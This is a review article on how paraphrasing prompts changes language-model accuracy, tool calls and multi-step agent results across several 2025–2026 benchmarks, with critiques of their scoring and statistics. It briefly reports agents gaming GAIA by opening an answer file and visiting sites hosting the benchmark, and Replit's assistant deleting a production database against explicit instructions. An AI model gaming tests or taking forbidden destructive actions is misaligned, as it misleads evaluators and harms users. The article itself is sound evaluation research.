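Even this much disagreement may hardly affect a model's average accuracy. Suppose a rewording changes 100 of 1,000 outcomes, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The typical net change is √100 = 10 questions, or one percentage point. Offsetting gains and losses could explain why Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, even though outcomes on 14% of the sampled questions changed at least once.

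In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured how much the effect of a prompt's wording depends on the question. Some phrasings are worse for nearly every question, which lowers the average, while others help with some questions and hurt with others, so their effects partly cancel. The second pattern, an interaction between phrasing and question, accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples across four models, and for more than 70% on some tasks.

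Sadrieh also found a possible cause in training. When a model was trained on several phrasings of the same examples, at least two phrasings pushed 57% of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in opposite directions. Methods that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

### More recent models

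*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared paraphrases with other small changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and no more than 1.2 for any of the six open models. Typos, spacing errors and similar changes to words lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5.

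The paraphrases may have been too easy because GPT-4o wrote them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewrite may standardize the language and so make a question easier to answer. Real customers' messages contain typos and rarely resemble GPT-4o's writing.

A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but even a swap between two neighboring models counted as a change. Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness between question difficulty and prompt changes. Prompt changes accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models and about half in most of the open ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include run-to-run variation and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

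*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter check of meaning. A model rewrote 285 dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living subject or an object, and the researchers kept the 262 rewrites that two judge models accepted on every criterion. The paraphrases produced no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the living subject first. Changes in opposite directions could have canceled out here too.

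### Reasoning problems and medical questions

De Zarzà and colleagues tested reasoning without tools by applying eight transformations to 19 problems and running each version once on each of seven models, at temperature 0.7. They scored each solution by the cosine similarity between its embedding and a reference solution's, and counted a response as stable if this score changed by less than 0.05. The share of stable responses ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

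Embedding similarity can stay high when a solution contains a wrong number, just as it does when a paraphrase changes a date, and it can be lower for a correct solution because it is shorter than the reference. The 1,024-token limit may also have cut off responses from models that reason at length.

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude from these scores that larger models are less robust than smaller ones in the same family, but their figures give this little support. 64.5% of the larger gpt-oss model's responses were stable, compared with 27.0% of the smaller one's, and the larger model was also steadier on the other two overall measures. The two Hermes models didn't differ significantly. Only the Qwen3 pair clearly fits the claim. Adding contrasts, the only transformation that may alter the meaning, lowered scores the most.

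*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models on 100 medical exam questions. According to the abstract, models "often break down under syntactic reordering", but the measured effects are much milder. The share of valid responses was 98–99% with the original wording, about 96% after substitutions of medical terms, and 93–95% after changes to sentence structure. Some of the substitutions are also doubtful. One example replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

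One of Alkaeed's examples is more relevant to agents than the averages are. The prompt asked for a reply in JSON, a format that programs can read, with fields named "answer" and "explanation". After a change in the prompt's vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis but named the "answer" field "My answer is". A program that reads the "answer" field would find nothing, even though a doctor would understand the reply.

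### Distance between paraphrases inside a model

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) explain the effect of wording by following two paraphrases through a model's layers. A language model turns a prompt into hidden states, lists of numbers that each layer updates. After the last layer, it converts them into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

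Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two paraphrases at the same layer, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the next token is y, for instance the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in log probability as if the function were a straight line near h₀:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient, written ∇, describes how steeply the log probability changes in each direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most

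‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖,

the steepness times the distance between the two paraphrases. If a model brought paraphrases to almost the same point, this limit would be close to zero and the next token would have almost the same probability.

Liu and Chu found that the distance between the hidden states of differently worded prompts grew through the layers of the models they tested, which had up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, it rose from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of gradient and distance still rose. Forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording. Typos moved the hidden states further than paraphrases did, probably because a misspelled word splits into different tokens. Typos also reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did in *Brittlebench*.

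However, the output can stay the same even when the limit is high. If h₁ − h₀ is perpendicular to the gradient, the approximate change is zero no matter how far apart the paraphrases are. A distance of 70 may also be too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

Liu and Chu contrast language models with an image classifier that brings the vectors for pictures of the same kind closer together. But they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, and the language model's distances of about 70 are not on that scale. Some of the growth in the language model's distances may reflect hidden states getting longer from layer to layer.

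### Combinations of words that support an answer

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ask which combinations of words lead a model to its answer. They hide different sets of words in the question and its options, and record a score v for the correct answer each time. The score is the log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of that answer. For two words a and b, the interaction is

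I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither).

This is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its words. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. For a larger set of words S, the formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′),

with the sum running over every subset S′ of S. If all these interactions are added to the score with every word hidden, the result is exactly the model's score for the full question. A question with n words has 2ⁿ possible combinations, but only a few have a large effect.

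The next step is to change the template slightly and recalculate the interactions. In one question, the model must choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. When "Answers" in the template became "ANSWERS", the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model changed its answer from dogs to chickens.

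Qin and colleagues applied this method to 50 open models. When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so two matching answers can depend on quite different combinations of words, and a third wording might change the answer. The split alone doesn't prove that a model reasons through these combinations, because any function can be split up exactly in this way and the partly hidden questions are unlike normal text.

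Models were less sensitive to prompt wording if they had more parameters or had been trained to follow instructions. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than models that send each token to a few specialized parts. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity, perhaps because they specify what the prompt otherwise leaves open. The finding on size contradicts the conclusion of de Zarzà and colleagues but fits their gpt-oss results.

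All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among only a few words. Interactions involving more than two-thirds of the words remained highly unstable. This instability could matter for agents, since the meaning of a request with several conditions may depend on many words at once.

### From written answers to tool calls

Tool choice is discrete, so a small change in probability can switch an agent from one action to another. Suppose an agent running at temperature zero must either cancel a subscription now or schedule the cancellation. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, a paraphrase that shifts the log odds by 0.05 can reverse the choice. If they are 99% and 1%, reversing it takes a shift of about 4.6. Most small shifts will leave the tool call unchanged, but a few will change it.

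Tools also accept less variation in form than judge models do. A judge model would accept "at the end of the billing period" as a correct answer, but Paddle's cancel tool requires the value "next_billing_period". A difference in form that is only a scoring artifact in a question-answering test can therefore be a real failure for an agent, though tests of tool calls also have scoring artifacts.

Liu and Chu analyze only a single next token and leave longer outputs to future work. But if two wordings lead an agent to different lookups at the first step, it continues with different information in each run, so its later inputs are no longer paraphrases of each other.

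Small differences can add up over many steps. If two runs had a 2% chance of diverging at each step, they would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of diverging within 20 steps. Some would still reach the same result, because an agent can often redo a mistaken lookup, but it can't undo a Stripe cancellation that took effect too early.

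## Experiments on single tool calls

The simplest paraphrase test of tool use gives a model one request and a short list of tools, then checks the one call it writes. In many of these tests, the tool never runs. Single-call tests can show how rewording affects the choice of tool, the argument values and the format of the call, without the differences that build up over a longer run. But the results depend heavily on the program that decides whether each call is correct.

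### A drop of 14 points

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, took 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and had Llama 3.1 70B reword the requests. The paraphrases had to preserve every argument value. For example, a question about a $200,000 property with "an annual depreciation rate of 3%" became one about an asset that "loses 3 percent of its worth each year". One of the researchers checked 50 paraphrases by hand and found no changes in meaning, though a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of a few percent.

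Nine models wrote calls for both versions. The table shows the percentage of calls the scorer accepted. The last column comes from a second experiment, which kept the original requests but gave the models more tools to choose from.

| Model | Original request | Reworded request | Original request, more tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
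| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

When requests were reworded, the average score fell from 94% to 80%, and individual models lost between 8% and 19% of their original score. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are doubtful, because the paper reports a loss of 11% but the model's scores imply 17%. All three of its scores are also identical to GPT-4o mini's, so one row may contain a copying error.

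### Correct calls that the scorer rejected

If these scores are right, rewording makes about one request in seven fail. But the scorer splits each call into a tool name and arguments and compares each value with a list of accepted values, without running the tool. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why the field had no standard benchmark before theirs, one of which is that it is hard to decide when a call is valid.

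One of the original requests is for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days. The answer key accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL" as the location. The paraphrase has "Miami,FL" instead, so the models passed "Miami, FL", which isn't on the list. The scorer therefore rejected a call that any reader would consider correct. It would have accepted "FL" alone, even though FL is a whole state and the user asked about one city.

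Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70–90% of the errors were mismatched argument values like this one, and they attribute most of the failures to the scoring method. That range is best read as an upper limit on the share of errors caused by scoring, because a genuine mistake, such as a depreciation rate of 5% instead of 3%, would also count as a mismatch. If every mismatch were harmless, the remaining 10–30% of errors would account for roughly 1 to 4 of the 14 lost points.

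Whether "Miami, FL" is harmless also depends on the tool. A weather service that looks up place names would probably accept it, but a tool that only accepts names from a fixed list would return an error. The leaderboard's second phase executes calls in a simulated environment, which could help settle such cases, but the study used only the first phase. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing the meaning of the values, using embeddings or a judge model. Embeddings seem risky because they often miss a changed number.

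Adding about three related tools to each task produced a smaller drop, from 94% to 90%, but clearer mistakes. When a user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent retrieved the table for the whole league, although another tool could look up the team directly. The requests kept the wording that the answer keys were written for, so fewer of these errors are likely to be scoring artifacts.

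### A smaller effect when names and numbers stay fixed

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed 199 tasks from five benchmarks in 22 ways. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One group of four changes affects the text that a model reads, by adding typos to the request or by paraphrasing the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions. On average, these changes lowered every model's score by less than 5 points.

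That average combines quite different effects. Typos lowered scores by about 8 points on average, paraphrased requests by 2 points, and each kind of reworded description by less than 1 point. Some of the loss from typos may be a scoring artifact. The generator had instructions to leave names alone, but in one task it produced "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith". An agent that copies those spellings into a hospital booking has followed the text it received, but a scorer that expects the correct names will reject the call.

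The measured drop in accuracy on paraphrased requests is small compared with its uncertainty. With 199 tasks, the 95% interval is about ±7 points for each accuracy and about ±9 points for the difference between a model's two accuracies. Of the 21 models, 18 did worse on the paraphrases, two did better and one had the same accuracy. This suggests a small real loss, but the 21 results aren't independent, because all the models received the same paraphrases and several are versions of the same base model.

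o4-mini had the largest loss, from 70.9% to 62.3%, or 17 tasks. The published interval for this difference includes zero, but it was calculated as if the two sets of results came from different tasks. In a paired test such as McNemar's, a net loss of 17 tasks would be statistically significant if no more than about 75 of the 199 outcomes changed. Even so, the largest of 21 losses is likely to be partly luck, and the study did not repeat runs to measure how much o4-mini's results vary when nothing is changed.

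Paraphrases may also change individual calls without changing overall accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pathology slides without tools. Paraphrases had no detectable effect on their accuracy, yet 8–23% of their answers changed. Zhou and colleagues report accuracies but not how many individual outcomes changed, so paraphrases may have changed more of their models' calls than the accuracies show.

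### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in the paraphrases probably explain much of the gap between 14 points and 2. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor write that many of their paraphrases changed the form of named entities, as in the Miami example. Zhou and colleagues told their generator not to change any locations, names, numbers or dates, so that problem should rarely arise. Some of their rewrites also changed very little. In one banking conversation, the only change was from "account number" to "account ID".

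GPT-5.4 judged 50 of these paraphrases and gave them all the top score for equivalence. In one of them, "What day is it today?" became "What is the date today?". A person might answer the first with "Saturday" and the second with "December 5", but both questions lead to the same tool.

The scoring rules differ too, and Zhou and colleagues use a separate set for each source benchmark:

| Source | Tasks | How the scorer treats arguments |
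|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 74 | ignores capitals in text and normalizes numbers |
| ToolEyes | 51 | the published rule mentions only the tool name |
| BFCL | 32 | required values must match; optional ones may be missing |
| RoTBench | 21 | compares every field |
| ToolAlpaca | 21 | accepts a partial match of the values |

On the ToolEyes tasks, about a quarter of the total, an agent that passed the wrong date because of a paraphrase would apparently lose no points. The 2-point figure may therefore leave out some real argument errors, while the 14-point figure includes many false ones. Removing the mismatches from the first study leaves roughly 1 to 4 points, close to the second study's result. Both studies suggest that rewording a request while keeping its names and numbers usually lowers accuracy on a single call by a few points, at least for models of this generation.

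### Comparing wording with misleading tools and runtime errors

Zhou and colleagues found much larger losses from other changes. Misleading information about the tools lowered scores by about 40 points on average, and errors while a tool was running lowered them by about 30. Both figures depend on debatable scoring decisions.

The misleading information typically concerns a rival tool whose name suggests that it is cheap or fast, although its description lists a higher cost. In some versions the correct tool also has an abbreviated name. One task asks for the capital of Brazil and offers the original tool, country_info.capital, and a new one, cou_info.cap. Only the new one is marked correct. A model that called the original tool with "Brazil" failed, even though the request doesn't mention cost and the user would presumably have received the right answer. The two versions with abbreviated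 names each lowered o4-mini's score by about 60 points, while the other four each lowered it by 10 to 16.

For runtime errors, the test replaces the result of the first tool call with an error message and gives credit if the model then makes the correct call. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but repeating a call with the same credentials is unlikely to help when the error is that they are invalid or expired. An agent that stops and tells the user about the problem still scores zero. o4-mini lost 61 points with the credentials error. It lost 9 with the timeout, about as many as it lost to paraphrases.

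Wording still had the smallest effect for most models, but the size of the gap depends as much on how the benchmark defines success as on how well the models interpreted the requests.

### Training on perturbed requests

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could make a model more robust. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a higher reward for correct tool names and arguments. They replaced their method's usual training set of about 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, spread evenly over 16 of the 22 kinds of change, and left out all the runtime errors. They compared the result with an existing model trained from the same 3-billion-parameter base with the same method, but on clean data.

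| Test condition | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Paraphrased requests | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Requests with typos | 56.3% | 60.3% |
| Misleading tool information | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | 32.3% | 41.2% |

The gain on paraphrased requests is two tasks out of 199. A third model, trained on a mixture of clean and altered examples, solved four fewer paraphrased tasks than the model trained on clean ones. Both differences are too small to mean much. The clean-trained model hadn't lost any accuracy to paraphrases, so training on altered examples had no loss to recover. Only about 250 of the altered examples contained a paraphrased request, and the reward didn't compare calls for two wordings of the same request. A training method that made this comparison might have more effect on a model that is sensitive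 to wording.

The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising, since the model's training data contained none. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to greater persistence. Cases where the model made no second call fell from 380 to 240, while incorrect second calls rose from 428 to 462. Persistence is useful when an agent looks up an account balance, but it could do harm when an agent sends a payment, because a call that times out may still have gone through.

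### Reports from deployed software

Zhou and colleagues collected problem reports from GitHub to show that such failures happen outside the laboratory. They reread every report and replaced two that didn't support the point they were cited for, one of which described a bug in a scorer. Four of the 22 kinds of change still have no report that matches them exactly.

Their example of a wording failure comes from LlamaIndex, a framework that connects language models to documents. A user asked the system to "summarise the document", but the request went to a search tool instead of one that summarizes the whole text. In an example of such a setup from the LlamaIndex documentation, a developer builds a summary index and a search index from the same data, and a router chooses between them for each query. A search tool retrieves only the passages most similar to the query, so a summary based on its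 results could miss most of the document.

This issue is weak evidence that the wording of a request affects tool choice, although *AgentRobustBench* cites it as a case of paraphrase. The benchmark's account doesn't include another wording that reached the right tool. Developers solved the problem by editing the tool descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions didn't distinguish the two tools clearly enough. Zhou and colleagues cite the same issue as evidence that rewording tool descriptions changes an agent's choice.

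Two other issues show that the exact text of a value can matter. In one, a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed. In the other, the description of a tool for searching logs gave "1h ago" as a default start time. Agents sent that text, but the tool accepted only forms such as "-1h", so the calls failed. Reports like these show that such failures can happen in deployed software, but not how often, because people don't file issues when a paraphrase works.

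### When the format breaks but the answer stays the same

A call can also fail because a program can't read it. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had no tools, but each answer had to be a JSON object with three fields: the category, a supporting quotation and three "trigger terms" from the text. The researchers wrote four versions of these instructions and ran each three times.

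Seven of the eight models chose the same category with each paraphrase as with the original instructions for at least 90% of the items, except that Llama-3-8B fell to 83% with one paraphrase. Olmo-3 did so for only 20–35%, but it also gave the same category in all three runs of the original instructions for just 34% of the items, so much of its inconsistency has little to do with wording.

The JSON was far less stable in some models. The table gives the share of answers from which a program could extract a valid object. The second column follows from the published prompts and isn't in the study's results.

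| Instructions | Do they call the trigger terms a list? | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | 98.6% | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| First paraphrase | no | 31.2% | 14.8% | 96.0% |
| Second paraphrase | yes | 97.9% | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Third paraphrase | no | 30.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |

Chance can't explain these drops, because with the original instructions, Qwen2.5-7B produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items, and Llama-3-8B did so for 89.8%.

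Maiti and Chowdhury conclude that rewording can disrupt the format while leaving the model's decision intact, but Qwen more likely failed because two of the paraphrases dropped an instruction. The original instructions and the second paraphrase say that the trigger terms must be a list. The first and third paraphrases, the two versions with which Qwen failed, say only that the field must contain three terms. In the published example of a failure, Qwen wrote the three terms one after another without the square brackets that JSON requires for a list. A more careful model could still have inferred the brackets from the request for valid JSON.

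Llama's results don't fit this explanation, since Llama failed with the second paraphrase and succeeded with the third. It seems sensitive to something in the wording. The 150-token limit on answers may have contributed to the failure, because any introductory text before the JSON would leave less room to finish it.

The developer writes the wording tested in this study and can keep one set of instructions after testing it, whereas customers' requests change all the time. But developers also revise their prompts, and an edit meant only to improve the style could break every call that depends on the format. The fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard includes tests of format sensitivity, web search and memory, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark.

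### Newer models and harder rewordings

Newer models seldom fail on format. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4, on tasks with 16 simulated tools. Missing calls and badly formed ones were comparatively rare. One part of the benchmark changes the user's request at three levels of severity, with these results for three of the models:

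| Model | Original | Light change | Medium change | Heavy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.4% | 87.0% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 99.0% | 88.5% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 95.3% | 83.9% | 55.7% |

The light changes lower these models' scores by 1 to 3 points, about as much as the paraphrases in *AgentRobustBench* do. The steep fall at the heavy level is weaker evidence about paraphrase, because only one of the four types of change is a rewording. The others make details vague, add distracting context or introduce a contradiction. When a request contradicts itself, asking the user may be the best response, but the scoring counts only a particular call as correct.

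Zheng and colleagues classify 89.9% of the failures on changed requests as wrong choices of tool. In the first study, by contrast, most errors were in the arguments. Part of the contrast comes from the tasks. One request asks for the metro route from a hotel to an exhibition, "not just the time", and the available tools include one for routes and another for travel times. If a rewording obscures that phrase, the wrong tool becomes a reasonable choice. The classification rule can also attribute an argument error to an earlier mistake in choosing the tool.

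A small experiment gives that rule some support. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 21 of 30 changed requests. When the researchers told it to reason step by step about the arguments, it again succeeded 21 times, as one would expect if the arguments weren't the main problem. But 30 tasks are too few to reliably detect a modest improvement.

Scoring is a source of error even here. Human annotators checked 86 calls from across the benchmark and disagreed with the scoring program about whether the call had succeeded in roughly one case in ten. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary requests, but it is still a reason to give little weight to a loss of 1 to 3 points.

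How a model makes its calls may also affect how much wording matters. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools improved accuracy on questions that a program can answer, but made comparisons between models depend more on the prompt's wording. In tasks about molecules, this extra sensitivity disappeared in the groups tested when models used their built-in tool-calling interface instead of writing the calls as plain text. It persisted in tasks about graphs and in tasks where a tool returned only an intermediate result that the model had to use correctly to reach the answer.

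## Experiments on multi-step software agents

An agent that takes many steps can correct a poor first call or compound the error, so rewording a task could matter less or more than it does for a single call. Much of the evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with five paraphrases of each task. The oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from March 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April or May 2026.

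The agents handled faulty tools and changed data formats well, but models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost to rewording, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. The newest models generally showed modest gains.

### Scores on two benchmarks

In the fault test, tools sometimes return errors. In the format test, dates, field names and the layout of responses change. Both tests use the same kind of ratio as the prompt robustness score.

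Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, averages each score over both benchmarks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives the GAIA scores separately, and together the two sources imply these averages for the 15 models:

| Test | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Changed formats | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Reworded requests | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Rewording lowered accuracy on GAIA by about 8 percentage points on average, clearly more than changed formats did. On τ-bench, it lowered accuracy only slightly more than changed formats did.

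The GAIA scores for rewording range from 0.66 to 1.00. An agent that answered 73.3% of the original questions correctly lost about 3 points when the questions were reworded, while one that answered 68.5% correctly lost about 16. The five most accurate agents averaged 0.88 and the five least accurate averaged 0.77, but the only agent to score 1.00 had an accuracy of 34.4%.

The next table gives the results for three models.

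| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA score | GAIA drop | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench score | τ-bench drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 4 points | 20.5% | 1.00 | none |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 9 points | 60.3% | 0.87 | 8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 6 points | 79.5% | about 0.99 | about 1 point |

GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.2 on GAIA looks large as a ratio but modest in percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 6 points, compared with 9 for GPT-5.2, and it started from nearly twice the accuracy, as Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 confirms. The tracker covers no model released after May 2026, so these scores may not describe current agents.

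Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest GAIA score in the study and a perfect score on τ-bench. It solved only about a fifth of the τ-bench tasks, so the perfect score is not a reason to use it. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, its compliance score was 0.359, meaning a judge model found a policy violation, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, in about 64% of cases.

### How large a drop 26 tasks can reveal

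GPT-5.2's success rate on τ-bench was 8 points lower with the paraphrases than with the original wording, a difference of six successful runs. The figures on Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page are consistent with 47 successes in 78 runs with the original wording and 41 in 78 with the paraphrases. That would mean three runs per task, although the paper describes five runs per task.

Chance alone could produce a difference of this size. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency, which measures how steadily an agent succeeds or fails when the wording stays the same, is 0.795. If p̂ is the success rate on each task, this implies

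mean of p̂(1 − p̂) = (1 − 0.795) / 4 ≈ 0.051.

With only three runs per task, this figure understates the true variance by a third, and the corrected value is 0.077. The difference in accuracy between two sets of 78 runs then has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.077 / 78) ≈ 0.044,

so 95% of chance differences fall within about ±9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, a tester would need one of about 12 points. For GPT-5.2, that corresponds to a score of 0.79 or lower.

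Even this precision depends on using the same 26 tasks for both conditions. GPT-5.2 solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so a comparison between two different sets of 26 tasks would have a range of about ±24 points. The narrower range applies only to these 26 tasks. The effect on other airline tasks is less certain because rewording may help with some and hurt with others.

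The cap at 1 also biases the scores downward. If rewording had no effect on an agent like GPT-5.2, chance would still raise its accuracy in about half of all tests and lower it in the other half. Only the losses would change the score, so it would average about 0.97. For Claude 3 Haiku, whose accuracy is small relative to the noise, the average would be about 0.91.

The average of 0.97 for tool faults on τ-bench is therefore about what we would expect if the faults had no effect. The average of 0.90 for rewording is probably lower than chance would produce across 15 models, which suggests a small real loss. But τ-bench can't reliably rank models that differ by a few hundredths.

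GAIA gives firmer results because it has 165 questions. If each question ran three times, the same calculation gives GPT-5.2 a range of about ±5 points, so its loss of 9 points is probably real. GPT-5.5's loss of 6 points is close to the edge of what chance could produce. Chance can't easily explain why one strong agent lost 16 points and another lost 3. Faulty paraphrases can't fully explain it either, since every agent received the same ones, although some models may be better at recovering the intended meaning from a careless paraphrase.

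### Why tool faults seemed harmless

The fault test was much milder than its description suggests. Each call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault. The published code then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent therefore sees a fault in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2%, of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would have about a 35% chance of seeing even one. By contrast, every run in the rewording test begins with a changed request.

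Nine out of ten faults are also easy to recognize because they are explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The rest return incomplete, garbled or empty data that an agent might mistake for a real answer, but such data would reach the agent in only about one call in 500.

The high fault scores are therefore weak evidence that agents recover well. Zhou and colleagues' models encountered an error in every task and lost about 30 points on average, partly because of debatable scoring rules. GPT-5.2 is an exception within the Princeton results, with a fault score of 0.62 on GAIA, lower than its score for rewording. The few visible faults can hardly explain a loss of about 13 points, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs.

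*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tests agents on harsher tool problems, adding noise to existing tasks while keeping them solvable. Its tool noise includes incomplete or faulty information from outside programs and databases, and its user noise includes confusing or contradictory instructions. Agents built on a wide range of models were sensitive to this noise. But a task can remain solvable after its instructions have changed in meaning, for instance if the agent can ask which of two contradictory demands to follow. Worse performance under user noise may therefore be due to changes in meaning as well as wording.

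### Why rewording cost more on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to how much freedom the agent has. An airline agent has a small set of valid actions, so it often makes the same booking even if it reads the request slightly differently. A GAIA agent may instead start a different web search, and later steps can compound the misunderstanding.

This is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. A τ-bench agent can ask the simulated customer about a detail that the paraphrase obscured, whereas a GAIA agent has only the question. GAIA's strict answer matching may also matter. If a paraphrase makes the instruction about the answer's format unclear, an agent can find the right information and still be marked wrong.

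The format test is a useful comparison because on GAIA it also changes the question. In one example, "What is the population of Paris in 2024-01-15?" becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." The average score is still 0.98, so lowercase names, polite filler and a different date format evidently do little harm.

The naturalistic paraphrases in the main results can also include typos, hedges such as "I think" and self-corrections such as "I mean...". The study gives one score for them all, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from new phrasing, typos or details that became harder to extract. Typos hurt performance more than paraphrases did in *Brittlebench*, and a misspelled name could be especially harmful on GAIA, where the agent may put it into a search engine.

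Leaked answers could also have exaggerated the effect of rewording. The Princeton researchers audited their software and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer and that some file paths included the benchmark's name. Some agents also went directly to websites with copies of GAIA. An exact question is easier to find on such a site than a paraphrase, so an agent that looked up answers might have seemed to misunderstand the new wording. The researchers say the final version removes the answers from the file, hides the benchmark's name and blocks common sites that host the questions. These changes address much of the problem, but agents may still be able to reach less common copies.

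Rabanser and colleagues report no systematic link between robustness and task difficulty on GAIA, whose three levels range from questions that take one or two steps to ones that take at least six. The claim is well supported for tool faults and changed formats, but a figure caption excludes prompt robustness from the scores that stay stable across levels. Each level contains only some of the 165 questions, so the safer conclusion is that the study found no clear trend. If misunderstandings build up over long searches, losses should be larger on the hardest questions, but the study doesn't establish that they are.

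### Changes in the plan

A ratio of accuracies can't show whether rewording changed the agent's plan, since the agent may succeed under both wordings by different routes. The Princeton study compares plans only between repeated runs of the original instruction, so its account of diverging web searches is an interpretation rather than a measurement. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's action sequences had a similarity score of only 0.53 even when the wording didn't change, so two quite different searches aren't evidence that rewording had an effect.

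The prompt robustness score counts completed tasks, so it also gives little information about forbidden actions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that testing prompt robustness could have given early warning about Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A tester could reword a request and check whether the agent still obeys a ban on deletion, but would have to record any forbidden action under each wording in addition to the score.

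Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, propose a statistical test that compares plans directly. Let r and r′ be two runs with the original instruction, and s and s′ two runs with the changed one. A function k measures how similar two runs are, with 1 for identical plans. The test estimates the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

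MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(r, s)],

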